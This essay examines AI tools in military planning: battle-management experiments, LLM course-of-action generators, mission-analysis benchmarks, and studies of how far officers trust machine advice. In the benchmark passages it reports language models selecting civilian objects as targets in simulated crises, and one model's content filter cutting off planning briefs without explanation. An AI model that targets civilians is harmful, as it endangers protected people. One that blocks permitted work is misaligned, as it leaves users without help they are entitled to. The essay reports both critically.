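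The software was about as accurate as the people, according to the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), and one correction to one algorithm would have raised its share of valid recommendations from 70% to over 90%. But the software produced 6,000 solutions to 20 problems, an average of 300 per problem, and if 30% are invalid, an officer gets about 90 plans for each problem that will not work. Major General Robert Claude described the errors as subtle in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). For example, the software might pick the wrong sensor for the weather, and an officer needs to know sensors well to notice.

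Estimates of the speed gain in this one experiment range from 16 times to about 400 times. The higher figure comes from comparing the software's ten plans in eight seconds with three plans in 16 minutes, so it counts every extra plan as a gain, whether or not anybody needed it.

The most quoted result comes from the third DASH, in September 2025. Seven teams built tools to write whole courses of action, and American, Canadian and British operators worked on the same kinds of problem. Henley reported for the Air Force, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, that people typically took around 19 minutes and that 48% of their plans were "viable and tactically valid". The software took under a minute, and 97% of the best tool's plans met that standard.

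Henley does not define "viable and tactically valid". Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the series, told her that the tools considered risk, fuel, time, routes and which aircraft should fly together, so a valid plan was presumably one that crews could carry out and that made tactical sense. It did not have to be the best plan, or even a good one. Henley also does not say who graded the plans, how many they graded or whether they knew which plans came from software. She compares the best tool's 97% with 48% for the people as a group, and gives no figures for the other tools. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part, thought some of the output was "about 80% solutions".

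Ohlund gave further caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately put the operators under stress and gave them problems outside their normal training, such as protecting a disabled, drifting Navy ship. One operator was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone worked from unclassified approximations of the real data, and the company behind the 97% figure had cleaned up the spreadsheets and rewritten the briefing material so that its program could read them. None of the tools was ready for operational use.

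Some of these caveats count in the software's favour, because war also brings unfamiliar problems, tired people and too much to read. The operators received about 20 pages of briefing and often forgot or misremembered them, whereas the best programs kept every detail. Experience can also narrow the options people consider. At the second DASH, Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger told DefenseScoop that when he needs a sensor he immediately thinks of a particular reconnaissance aircraft, although a satellite might do the job without endangering a crew. The commander at the highway overpass likewise settled on a ladder belt and did not think of a rope.

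A validity grade cannot measure how well a plan would work against an enemy who reacts to it, or whether commanders choose better when they have more options. The simulation also left out the weather, so people announced airfield closures and delays themselves.

In May 2026 the Air Force linked three tools in a chain: the first identified possible targets, the second matched weapons to them and the third wrote courses of action. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026), Captain Adam Sochia reported that his team could finish five or six taskings in the time that one had taken a week earlier. Ohlund's analysts were still working on the data, and he gave no accuracy figures. Those figures matter more for a chain because errors accumulate. If each tool is right nine times out of ten and their mistakes are unrelated, the chain is right about 73% of the time.

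The series is also moving to problems whose solutions are harder to score. Ohlund told Henley, in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, that crews would now have to weigh trade-offs "when there is no perfect answer". Many plans will be valid for such problems, and the commander will have to decide which risk to take.

### How a language model writes a course of action

The companies in DASH took part anonymously, but two scientists at the US Army's research laboratory published the full instructions for an earlier system. Goecks and Waytowich (2024), in *COA-GPT*, used GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, and did not retrain it. They put everything it needed to know into the text they gave it:

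1. The instructions tell the model that it assists a commander. They include a few sentences of doctrine on types of attack and defence, and limit it to two commands. A unit can move to a point and fight whatever it meets, or attack one particular enemy unit.
2. The user adds the objective, a description of the ground, and a list of every unit with its type and position.
3. The model writes a plan with a name, a short explanation and one command for each friendly unit.
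4. The user asks for changes in ordinary language, and the model rewrites the plan.
5. Once the user approves it, a simulator plays the plan out several times and reports the score and the losses.

The template required the model to explain why each plan was feasible, acceptable, suitable and distinguishable from the others. Armies use these criteria to test plans, and a staff officer may find that a plan fails them. The template required only reasons why the plan would pass, so even a bad plan would come with a justification.

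Goecks and Waytowich tested the system in StarCraft II, a video game they had adapted to represent an attack across a river with four bridges. The system's best version produced plans in seconds and scored 3.4% below a human expert. However, the researchers supplied a good part of the tactical plan. After the first draft, they told the system to send both aviation units against the enemy's aviation, and after the second, to split the main force and attack both enemy artillery units. The enemy also mostly stayed in fixed positions.

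COA-GPT also lost more of its own units than the human expert did. The researchers suggest this happened because it gave each unit one command at the start, while the expert could change orders throughout the battle. The score only partly reflected these losses. Each unit that crossed a bridge added 10 points, and each unit the enemy destroyed took 10 away, so a unit that crossed and was then destroyed had no net effect on the score, though a commander would probably still count it as a loss.

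Newer designs split the work among several models and test the plan before anyone sees it. The system in *IFPV* (2026) uses four LLM agents, called Pathfinder, Analyst, Planner and Validator, to turn the commander's intent into a sequence of actions for each platform. It then runs the plan against a simulated adversary and feeds the results back. Mission success was 19.4% higher than with an LLM that wrote its plan in a single step, and the average cost of the operation was 41.7% lower. The simulation restores the war game that hurried staffs tend to skip, but it tests the plan only against the enemy that the programmers imagined. The results also come from a comparison with a simpler program, so they don't show how the system's plans would compare with a human staff's.

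COA-GPT's score did not account for civilians. Toby Drinkall tested how language models treat civilians in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), a benchmark of legal and moral risk. He ran 90 simulated crises in three regions, with GPT-4o (released in May 2024), Llama 3.1 (July 2024) or Gemini 2.5 (2025) choosing the targets. All three models attacked civilian objects, which international humanitarian law forbids. Llama 3.1 chose an average of 3.47 such targets per simulation, and Gemini 2.5 chose 0.90. The models also accepted more civilian casualties in later turns of a crisis than in early ones.

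These models are old by the standards of late 2026, and they acted without the lawyers and target vetting that a real headquarters has, so the rates are weak evidence about current systems in use. The gap between the models is harder to dismiss, because a headquarters that swaps one model for another may also change how much civilian harm its drafts propose without anyone deciding to.

### What the first draft misses

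A staff has to do a mission analysis before it can devise plans, and the brigade at Fort Polk let an AI tool draft its analysis. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models do this task. Most of the researchers work for Scale AI, which makes a military planning assistant called Donovan, so the company had little to gain from a poor result.

Planning experts wrote ten fictional crises, each with a packet of ten to twelve documents. They also wrote a total of 1,257 requirements for a competent analysis. Twenty AI models each wrote several briefs for every crisis, with up to 3,000 words per brief, and another model marked the briefs against the requirements. The best model, Muse Spark 1.3, met 62% of them.

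The models did best on requirements that a single document stated outright. Across the main group of 16 models, the briefs met 58% of these, 49% of those that needed several documents, and 33% of those that no document stated and the planner had to infer. The models handled constraints well (72%) but were poor at working out what the commander still needed to know (31%) and which decisions lay ahead (38%).

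At least 60% of the failures were omissions, and fewer than 2% were incorrect or unsupported statements. In one scenario, the packet named seven partner governments, but the brief called them only "willing regional partners", which is accurate but too vague for planning overflight permissions. The same brief listed the regime's weaknesses in one section and called for the release of evidence of its killings in another, but never explained how protecting civilians would weaken the regime, which was the point of the operation.

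The experts had also listed specific mistakes, such as treating an unconfirmed report as fact, and the average brief contained three to five of them. Models that did more reasoning did no better overall. Claude Fable 5.1's content filter cut off every brief for one crisis and four out of five for another, with no explanation.

The 38% figure for the best model doesn't show how it compares with a staff, because no human planners wrote briefs for comparison. People who had to fit a crisis into 3,000 words would leave things out too, and the models' scores went up when the researchers removed the word limit. The planners who checked the marking also disagreed quite often. Four of them marked the same 190 items and split evenly on 26, so whether a brief has missed something is partly a matter of opinion. The pattern of scores is more informative than the total, because the models were weakest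 at the part of the work that depends most on judgement, and nothing in the text showed this.

### How a summary misleads without a false sentence

An accurate document can mislead by omission, among other ways. In the invented example below, the left column shows the summary that the brigade holding the river receives, and the right column shows what the software left out.

| AI-prepared summary, 06:00 | What the reports also contained |
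|---|---|
| Imagery shows the enemy's armoured brigade in the woods opposite the northern bridge. | The pictures date from 16:00 yesterday. Cloud has covered the woods since then. |
| Three reports indicate that the enemy will cross at the northern bridge. | All three repeat what one prisoner told one battalion. The interrogator did not know whether to believe him. |
| The engineers' survey found the southern ford too soft for tanks. | The survey is eight days old and followed heavy rain. The weather has been dry since. |
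| Enemy artillery fire has halved, which is consistent with a shortage of ammunition. | It is also consistent with saving shells for an attack, which is what the senior analyst believes. |
| Enemy options, most likely first: (1) cross at the northern bridge; (2) cross at both points; (3) cross at the southern ford. | The software ranked these by the number of reports that supported each. |
| | At 03:00 a patrol near the southern ford heard tracked vehicles. No other unit reported them. |

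A commander who reads only the summary on the left will probably put the reserve near the northern bridge, although the other column gives good reason to worry about the southern ford. Checking the summary's facts would not help, because they are all correct.

The three reports look like confirmation, but all three rest on one prisoner's word. Before the Iraq war, the Pentagon's intelligence agency circulated almost a hundred reports from one informant, codenamed Curveball, who later admitted he had invented his story about mobile germ-weapons laboratories. An LLM can make this kind of repetition harder to notice because it rewords each version. In the example, the duplicates also pushed the northern bridge to the top of the ranking, and a commander with five minutes may not read beyond the first option.

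Old information causes trouble for a similar reason, since the sentence about the ford doesn't show how old the information is. In 1999 NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people, partly because American databases still listed the embassy at its previous address.

The phrase "consistent with a shortage" in the line about artillery reads like a finding, but it is a weak claim because many things are consistent with a shortage. Stating the analyst's doubt would have taken one more sentence. Software instructed to be brief will often cut that kind of sentence first, since it adds no new fact.

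A half-page summary of fifty pages has to leave out most of them, whether a person or a program writes it. But the commander can call a human author and ask what worried them, and that person may remember the patrol. The program could print the time of every observation, count original sources instead of reports, and trace three reports back to one prisoner faster than a tired intelligence officer. That would fix most of the problems in the table. The omission of the patrol's report is harder to fix, because an isolated report of engine noise seems worth including only to somebody who already suspects the southern ford.

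### What happens to the staff's own thinking

*AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026, in *Military Strategy Magazine*) describes two exercises at the US Army War College in July 2025. In the first, a team playing a war game set in the Pacific asked Donovan, an AI system then running on GPT-4o, for a solution as soon as the rules allowed. The plan looked sound but ignored the limits on the team's resources. The players noticed this half an hour into the game, but one of them still defended the plan, saying "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf think the team nearly lost the game because of the delay. This was one player in one game, so finding out how often officers defer like this would take experiments on trust.

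In the second exercise, students worked out an American response to a Chinese cyber-attack. The scenario did not mention Taiwan, and neither the students nor Donovan brought it up. The lead facilitator noticed the omission. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude, much as Johnson did, that AI by its nature cannot reason abductively, which means inferring a plausible explanation in a situation without precedent. Their evidence, which they call anecdotal, does not support such a general claim, since the students also missed Taiwan and people can reason this way. In MA-Bench, newer models met a third of the requirements that appeared in no document, which suggests that they can make such inferences, but not reliably enough for a staff to count on them.

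Pfaff (2026), also at the War College, takes almost the opposite view in *Fighting with Data* and thinks AI is particularly valuable for abductive reasoning. In his example, a program detects that some armoured vehicles are spread too widely for a defence and too irregularly for an attack. Soldiers suggest that the formation might be a feint, or might be protecting something valuable such as air defences. They set the program to search for radio signals and supply vehicles that would fit either explanation, and it updates its assessment as evidence comes in. People still propose some of the explanations and decide what to do.

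Pfaff mainly argues that AI redistributes thinking across a staff as well as speeding it up. People used to collect reports, compare them and build a picture of the situation. Increasingly, software sorts the data, flags what is unusual and offers possible explanations, while people interpret the picture and judge the risks. His example is the 18th Airborne Corps' targeting cell, which he thinks could be small because software had taken over part of the thinking. In his view, faster work alone would not explain the cell's size.

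When AI prepares a plan, officers may miss what they would have learned by planning. In 1957 President Eisenhower, who had commanded the Allied invasion of Normandy, repeated a saying he had heard in the Army: "Plans are worthless, but planning is everything." A plan rarely survives for long, but officers who have argued over it know why the reserve is where it is, which assumptions were shaky and what they rejected. That knowledge helps them improvise when the enemy does something unexpected. Wilcox and Metcalf make a related point when they write that good staff officers "own" a problem, as if its outcome would affect them personally. If officers learn the situation by assembling the picture, software that assembles it for them may leave them less able to interpret it, and interpretation is the job Pfaff wants them to keep.

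None of these studies measured this. An exercise could test it by giving half the staffs a finished AI plan and having the other half write their own, then making both plans unworkable on the second day and comparing how quickly the staffs recover. The AI-assisted staffs might still recover faster. A staff that gets its draft in an hour can spend the rest of the day on the war game and the rehearsal, which officers also learn from, if the headquarters doesn't just issue the order earlier.

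### Assessments that nobody can check in time

Pfaff also explains why a good record is not enough to justify trusting a plan. If software labels an object as a tank, an analyst can check the picture, and after a few thousand pictures the unit knows how often the software is right. But nobody can check an assessment of what the enemy intends beforehand, and people may still disagree about it afterwards. A plan's outcome may not show whether the plan was good, because a plan can succeed by luck or fail despite being the best one available.

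Pfaff proposes judging people and machines together by how well they fit their surroundings, that is, whether they make the battlefield easier to understand, help people form plausible explanations, and improve decisions over time through feedback. These criteria are sensible, but the last one brings back the original problem, since a staff that cannot tell whether a decision was good cannot tell whether its decisions are improving. Pfaff is also too pessimistic about track records. One forecast proves little, but two hundred dated forecasts can show whether events given an 80% chance happen about 80% of the time. Weather services test their forecasts this way, though the method works less well for wars, which are rare and differ from each other.

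Officials in the American services report a similar divide. *Where AI is — and isn’t — accelerating military missions today* (Mitchell, 2026) quotes Paul Damchik, a senior technical adviser on Army intelligence, who praised automated target recognition for taking a huge burden off analysts. But he said in November 2026 that automated analysis "doesn't exist today". Keith Hardiman, the Air Force's deputy chief information officer, found AI useful for personnel work and logistics and blamed inflated promises on a misunderstanding of what it is for. These are two officials' impressions from a conference panel. LLMs certainly do draft intelligence assessments, but Damchik's point was that they cannot yet replace the analyst. The successes he and Hardiman named were mostly in work where people can soon find out whether the software was right, which is also where Kahneman and Klein would expect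 human intuition to be reliable.

Companies nonetheless sell predictions. Rhombus Power, a Californian firm, says its AI platform forecast North Korean missile launches, Iranian attacks and, above all, Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. Its chief executive, Anshu Roy, said the system had predicted the invasion "months in advance almost to the day", and wrote to Ukraine's defence minister that it had been accurate to within 12 hours. In 2025 the firm won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million.

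The reporter Kyle Rempfer examined these claims for the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, in *How DOD Insiders Opened Doors for a Firm Selling ‘Predictive’ AI* (October 2026). He drew on former employees, officials, emails and military assessments, and found that Rhombus often failed to deliver what it had advertised. Staff in at least one command believed the firm was using its connections with senior leaders to cover up the product's failures. A former vice president has also sued, accusing Rhombus of failing to report foreign contacts and mishandling classified information to make its products look more capable than they were. A Rhombus spokesperson replied that an outside law firm had investigated the former vice president's allegations and found no corroborating evidence.

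That reply concerns the lawsuit, and even if the law firm is right, it has no bearing on how good the Ukraine forecast was. An early warning alone would not have been remarkable, because by the start of December 2021 American newspapers were reporting an intelligence assessment that Russia might invade early the next year with as many as 175,000 troops. Naming the day months ahead would have been extraordinary. To show that the system did this, Rhombus would need to present the forecast with evidence of when it was made that outsiders could verify, along with every other attack the system had predicted in the same period, including those that never happened.

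## Do officers trust machine recommendations too much or too little?

An officer who cannot check an assessment in time still has to decide how much weight to give it. Ideally the officer has calibrated trust, which means relying on a system in proportion to its accuracy in the case at hand. Writers on military AI often use two accidents as examples of too little and too much trust. The crew of the *Vincennes* supposedly ignored correct information from their computer in 1988, and the crews of American Patriot missile batteries believed a computer that was wrong in 2003. The official inquiries support the Patriot account much better than the *Vincennes* one.

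### The *Vincennes* and the Patriots

The Aegis combat system on the ship that shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988 did not identify types of aircraft. In an endorsement to the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that nobody had ever advertised the system as capable of this and that it was "still a matter for human judgment". The sensors had collected accurate data, and the people on board misread them. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) gives a common but incorrect version of the disaster, in which Aegis correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner and the crew rejected the identification.

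The airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that Iranian fighters also used, while the *Vincennes* was exchanging fire with Iranian gunboats. Aircraft carry transponders that answer a radio query with a code. An operator queried the new contact and got back a military code that American intelligence associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The airliner was not sending that code. The operator had set the equipment to listen around the airfield, and because it did not follow moving targets automatically, it had probably picked up another aircraft on the ground there.

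Aegis also detected the airliner's civilian code. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, the officer coordinating air defence accepted the military code because Iranian military aircraft transmitted both. A sailor looked for the flight in the published timetable but missed it, partly because the room was dark and the flight crossed a time zone and was running late. Less than about half a minute before the captain decided to fire, a crew member reported that the aircraft was losing height, although the ship's own data correctly showed it climbing.

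The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew* reported that Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, thought stress and "unconscious distortion of data" might have played a major role. Once the crew believed they were watching an F-14, they seem to have read its numbers as an F-14's. They gave one signal too much weight and misread another, but the machine had made no recommendation for them to reject, so the *Vincennes* is a weak example of algorithm aversion.

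Crowe doubted that correct readings would have changed the outcome. The crew had already labelled the contact "unidentified assumed hostile", and the captain had less than five minutes to decide. Crowe, a naval officer judging a naval captain, may have been generous, but the shortage of time is hard to dispute.

The Patriot cases fit automation bias better. On 23 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning to base, killing both crew members. A British board of inquiry found that the software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The Tornado did not answer the transponder query. The battery's crew, who had about a minute to decide, believed they were the target and fired. Their training had concentrated on recognising threats and neglected false alarms. The board thought that if the battery's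 crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

Ten days later, another Patriot unit's equipment misidentified a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile, and the unit shot the jet down, killing the pilot. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that the Patriot operated largely automatically and that the Army had trained operators to trust its software.

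Trust in the machine was only one cause of the Tornado's loss. The British board also criticised the software's definition of an anti-radiation missile as too broad, concluded that the Tornado's transponder had probably failed, and noted that the battery lacked the communications for a wider picture of the sky. A more sceptical crew would have had few ways to test their doubts in the minute available.

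Accidents are also a poor sample. Inquiries study the occasions when people died because someone trusted or distrusted a machine, not the ones when Patriot crews trusted the same software and shot down real Iraqi missiles. To learn how often people wrongly accept or reject a machine's advice, researchers have to give them both good and bad advice and count how often they follow each.

### Why people might err in either direction

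Psychologists explain automation bias mainly by effort. Checking a machine's answer takes work, and busy people use the answer as a substitute for looking.

Fear of guilt or blame may also lead officers to follow machine recommendations. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, describe "moral buffering", in which people share a decision with a machine, often without realising it, to spare themselves guilt if it ends badly. An officer might then follow software while privately doubting it, because following the approved system is easier to defend than overruling it.

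Algorithm aversion often begins with a visible mistake. In experiments published in 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues found that people who had watched an algorithm make errors tended to avoid it afterwards, even if they had also seen it outperform a human forecaster. Obvious errors put people off more than equally bad ones that are harder to spot.

Experts are prone to this too. CUHK Business School's *Training and AI Aversion* found that trained experts were slightly more willing to accept AI advice than a control group with the same experience of the task. But they reduced their reliance more sharply after seeing the AI do badly, and increased it after the AI beat them. That is reasonable if one result is a good predictor of the next, but in war it often isn't.

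These findings are a problem for a headquarters that uses LLMs, because their mistakes tend to read well. A staff might lose trust in a good program over a garbled grid reference, but would trust it no less after a smooth summary that left out a patrol near a ford, because the omission is hard to notice.

### The West Point experiment

In May 2025 Kahn and her colleagues surveyed 236 cadets at the US Military Academy. The cadets looked at pictures of partly hidden aircraft, for 10 or 7 seconds each, and decided from the wings and tail whether each aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. An adviser then usually gave an opinion, and the cadets could keep their answer or change it. The researchers described the adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still undergoing testing. Each cadet judged five easier pictures and then five harder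 ones, and the researchers made the advice right or wrong at random.

Kahn and colleagues drew the comparison group for West Point from an earlier study by Horowitz and Kahn (2024), which gave the same task to 9,000 adults in nine countries. They selected the 702 participants who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The earlier study found a pattern resembling the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their grasp of it. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice, those with a little more relied on it too much, and the tendency levelled off among the most knowledgeable.

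In the easier rounds, where a careful look could settle the question, the cadets switched to the AI's wrong answer in 20 of 516 trials (3.9%), and the civilians in 143 of 1,592 (9.0%).

Later in the paper, the rates of following wrong advice are 8.3% and 18.2%, mainly because they are based only on trials in which the AI was wrong. The 516 and 1,592 trials also include those in which it was right. Trials with wrong advice were about half the total, so counting only those roughly doubles the rates. The later figures come from a regression, a statistical model that adjusts for differences such as age, sex and practice scores.

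The higher figures are more useful. When the AI was wrong, its advice changed about one in twelve of the cadets' answers and nearly one in five of the civilians' answers. Even these rates understate the advice's influence, because they include people who had already made the same mistake as the AI and had no reason to switch.

Kahn and colleagues also report algorithm aversion in about 45% of trials in both groups, and conclude that people discount good advice far more often than they accept bad advice. This is doubtful because the total of 516 trials seems to include every easier round with AI advice, whether or not the advice contradicted the cadet. If 236 cadets each had five easier rounds, and the AI gave advice in four-ninths of them, there would be about 524 such rounds.

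The AI was right in about 258 of those trials. The paper reports 229 cases of aversion, which would mean that cadets rejected nearly nine in ten correct recommendations. That is hard to believe, because they had identified 77% of the aircraft correctly during practice. The researchers probably counted every trial in which the AI was right and the cadet's answer stayed the same, including the many in which the cadet was already right and agreed with the AI.

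Suppose the cadets' first answers were right in 77% of those 258 trials. Good advice would then have contradicted a wrong answer about 59 times, and the cadets accepted it about 29 times. They would have rejected it in about half of those cases, or 6% of all 516 trials instead of 44%. This estimate is rough because the practice rounds were easier. Kahn and colleagues warn that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer, but if the count includes people who agreed with the AI, that is a much bigger problem with the measure.

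The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when they were told the adviser had been extensively tested, and it made little difference whether the adviser was an AI or a human. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of calibrated trust. Preferring a tested system would be sensible in a real headquarters, but in the experiment the "tested" adviser was no more accurate than the other one. Both were right about half the time, which is no better than guessing on a question with two possible answers. The cadets were responding to a description of the system's quality.

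It is also unclear why the cadets did better than the civilians. The civilians had identified only 52% of the aircraft correctly in practice, barely better than guessing, so most had little reason to stick to their own answers. The regression adjusts for practice scores, but five practice pictures are a crude measure of skill. Knowledge and experience of AI did not predict who would follow wrong advice, which counts against the suggestion that West Point's AI education made the difference.

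The dates are a further problem, because the civilians took part in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Kahn and colleagues reply that identifying aircraft does not depend on knowing about technology and that most people's understanding of AI has probably changed little. But they were measuring reliance on AI, and three years of using chatbots could easily affect that. Because the two groups' dates don't overlap, no statistical adjustment can separate the effect of the date from the effect of military training. A sample of American students at civilian universities in 2025 would have been a much better comparison. Horowitz himself said in Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) that the cadets' training was "probably not representative of the average military right now".

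### Who says the target is valid?

Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross studied a decision closer to a commander's in *Black Box Warfare* (2026). They reconstructed the interface and functions of a real AI targeting system and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. According to the University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, the plan was to give participants simulated targeting decisions, with intelligence from either an AI or human analysts.

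*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) summarises a study in which participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from an algorithm, especially if the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. More detailed information closed the gap. The study's abstract, reprinted in *AI for Military Support* (Schneier, 2026), calls the results "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion".

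This result matters because many lawyers and ethicists had assumed that soldiers would defer to the machine. But the experiments measured officers' willingness to approve strikes, not whether they were right to approve them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that officers approve 70 out of 100 strikes proposed by analysts and 60 out of 100 proposed by software. If 80 in each hundred are lawful and sound, the officers are too cautious about both, and more so about the software. If only 40 are, they approve too many of both, and their greater suspicion of the software saves lives. The experiments would show the same ten-point gap in both cases. For the same reason, Shereshevsky's statement that the team found no automation bias can mean only that people did not favour the machine over human analysts. They might still have approved bad strikes from either.

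More detail can help an officer notice that a case is weak, but it can also make a weak case look strong. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the best designs make users think critically and verify the output independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

A good explanation lets the reader check the recommendation. If the software shows an image with its date, an officer can see that nobody has looked at the building since yesterday. A paragraph on why the building is a valid target may only repeat the software's conclusion at greater length, like the justifications that COA-GPT had to write for every plan. To find out whether an interface's explanations help officers check recommendations, researchers would have to include them with both good and bad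 recommendations and see whether approval rises only for the good ones.

Shereshevsky stresses that this is one study with clear limits. A simulated strike also lacks the pressure of a campaign. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) repeats disputed reports of 20-second approvals in Gaza. At that speed, an officer could hardly have read the fuller information that closed the gap.

### Labels on a gunsight

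Dobos and colleagues measured what people did in cases with a known right answer. In August and September 2024, they showed 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy a dozen short films that simulated the view through the sight of a remotely controlled gun. A stranger approached friendly soldiers, carrying a weapon in some films and a camera or phone in others. The trainees were allowed to click to shoot only if they had positively identified hostile intent. In some films, the objects had labels like those of a real recognition program, and some of the labels were wrong.

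The labels made no statistically significant difference, whether they were right or wrong. Dobos and colleagues suggest that the trainees trusted their own eyes. The researchers had also warned the trainees that the labels might be inaccurate, which may have led some to ignore the labels.

The trainees' own visual judgement was unreliable, though. In the films where the stranger held either a rifle or a camera, the published coefficients imply, on a standard logistic model, that the trainees made the right decision about nine times in ten for the rifle but only about three times in ten for the camera, which means they usually shot the person with the camera. They badly needed help with this distinction, but even a correct label did not produce a detectable improvement. With 81 people the estimates are imprecise, so the labels may have had a moderate effect that the experiment missed. Still,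 this result is a better reason to worry about too little reliance than the aversion figure from West Point is.

### What senior officers say they want

In October 2023, Paul Lushenko of the US Army War College surveyed a more senior group, officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges. He used a conjoint experiment, in which people rate imaginary systems whose features the researcher varies, to find out which features matter to them. He varied nine attributes, covering how forces would use the AI, what would result and who would oversee it (*Trust but Verify*, Modern War Institute).

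*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports that officers trusted AI more if it had non-lethal uses, was precise, left some control to humans and was subject to international oversight. They also weighed harm to civilians and soldiers against the success of the mission. *Trust but verify* (Lushenko, 2024) reports that officers questioned the merits of teaming up with machines at all in an imagined war with an adversary of similar strength.

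Lushenko thinks the results contradict scholars who claim that soldiers uncritically defer to machines. The results do show that senior officers have considered views about which systems deserve trust, but an officer with such views can still accept a draft at two in the morning because it looks finished. The War College player who defended Donovan's flawed plan might have answered a questionnaire just as carefully.

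### Why the results differ

| Study | Participants | What they did | Result | Did it test accuracy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kahn and colleagues | 236 US cadets and 702 civilians | Identified aircraft, then saw advice | Wrong AI advice changed 8.3% of cadets' and 18.2% of civilians' answers | Yes |
| *Black Box Warfare* | 2,015 Israeli military personnel | Judged simulated strikes | Less approval for machine-sourced strikes until people had more detail | No |
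| Dobos and colleagues | 81 Australian trainee officers | Shot or held fire | AI labels had no detectable effect | Yes |
| Lushenko | Officers at two US war colleges | Rated imaginary AI systems | More trust with precision, human control and oversight | No |

The findings conflict less than they appear to, because the tasks were different. The cadets and the Australian trainees could compare the machine's answer with a wing or a camera they had seen for themselves. An officer reading an assessment of enemy intentions usually has no such evidence to check it against, and an officer who hasn't formed a judgement will find it much harder to disagree with the machine. The cadets had also committed to an answer before they received the advice, and the survey reminded them of it. In a headquarters that uses AI for first drafts, officers see the machine's answer before they have given their own.

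People with the same degree of trust in a machine could also look sceptical or deferential depending on what happens if they do nothing. In the aircraft task, doing nothing left the participant's own answer in place, and in the Australian films it meant the gun did not fire, so reluctance to act looked like independence from the machine. A Patriot in automatic mode, by contrast, would fire unless someone stopped it. An AI-drafted order is somewhere between these, because it needs a signature, but signing takes far less effort than rewriting.

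High stakes seem to make people warier of machines, as the collateral damage result from Israel suggests. Time pressure may make them less wary, because it makes checking harder. The West Point task had a time limit and an imaginary war, but the cadets faced no consequences for getting it wrong. The course director gave them bonus points worth 0.1% of their course total for completing the survey, however well they did.

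The survey may differ most from real use in how accurate the adviser was and how often the cadets used it. The cadets took about twelve minutes to finish the survey and saw an adviser that was right half the time, whereas an analyst might use a targeting program for months and find it right almost every day. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. Users who come to trust an accurate program can therefore become less likely to catch its next mistake.

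Checking a more accurate program less carefully need not lead to more mistakes. Suppose a program labels 1,000 items with 90% accuracy, and the staff reviewing them catches half of the 100 errors, so 50 get through. With a program that is 99% accurate, the staff gets careless and catches only one of the ten errors, so nine get through. By the usual measure the staff now shows more automation bias, but it makes far fewer mistakes. If the enemy then learns to fool the better program and its accuracy drops to 80%, a staff still catching one error in ten will let 180 through. In peacetime the carelessness would look like efficiency, and the staff would discover the harm only when the enemy adapted.

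### Long documents, tired readers and missing facts

Participants in these experiments judged a picture, a film clip, a strike proposal or the description of a system, not a forty-page plan. None of the studies tested a staff that had worked through the night, and none followed a document through a headquarters, where the intelligence officer may assume that the planners will check it and the planners may assume that the intelligence officer already has. Most of the studies also used people with little or no experience of command. The war college officers had plenty, but they only rated imaginary systems. So no study has yet directly tested what experienced commanders do when a document contradicts their own sense of a situation.

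The experiments on reliance have mostly tested how people react to false statements, and the biggest gap is in how they react to omissions. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their design could detect people following wrong advice but not overlooking something the AI had failed to mention. The Australian trainees could see the whole scene, with or without labels. Yet the AI-written mission analyses in MA-Bench hardly ever contained false statements and failed mainly by leaving things out.

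Scepticism does not help much with omissions. A commander who distrusts the 06:00 summary at the river might hold back the reserve and ask for a second opinion, but would still not learn what the patrol heard near the southern ford, which the summary left out.

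## How can a commander combine experience with an AI's analysis?

A commander who uses both experience and an AI's analysis should do better than one who relies on either alone, but that depends on how the commander combines them. Psychologists have studied a version of this problem since the 1920s, at first with scoring rules on paper instead of software.

### The formula and the broken leg

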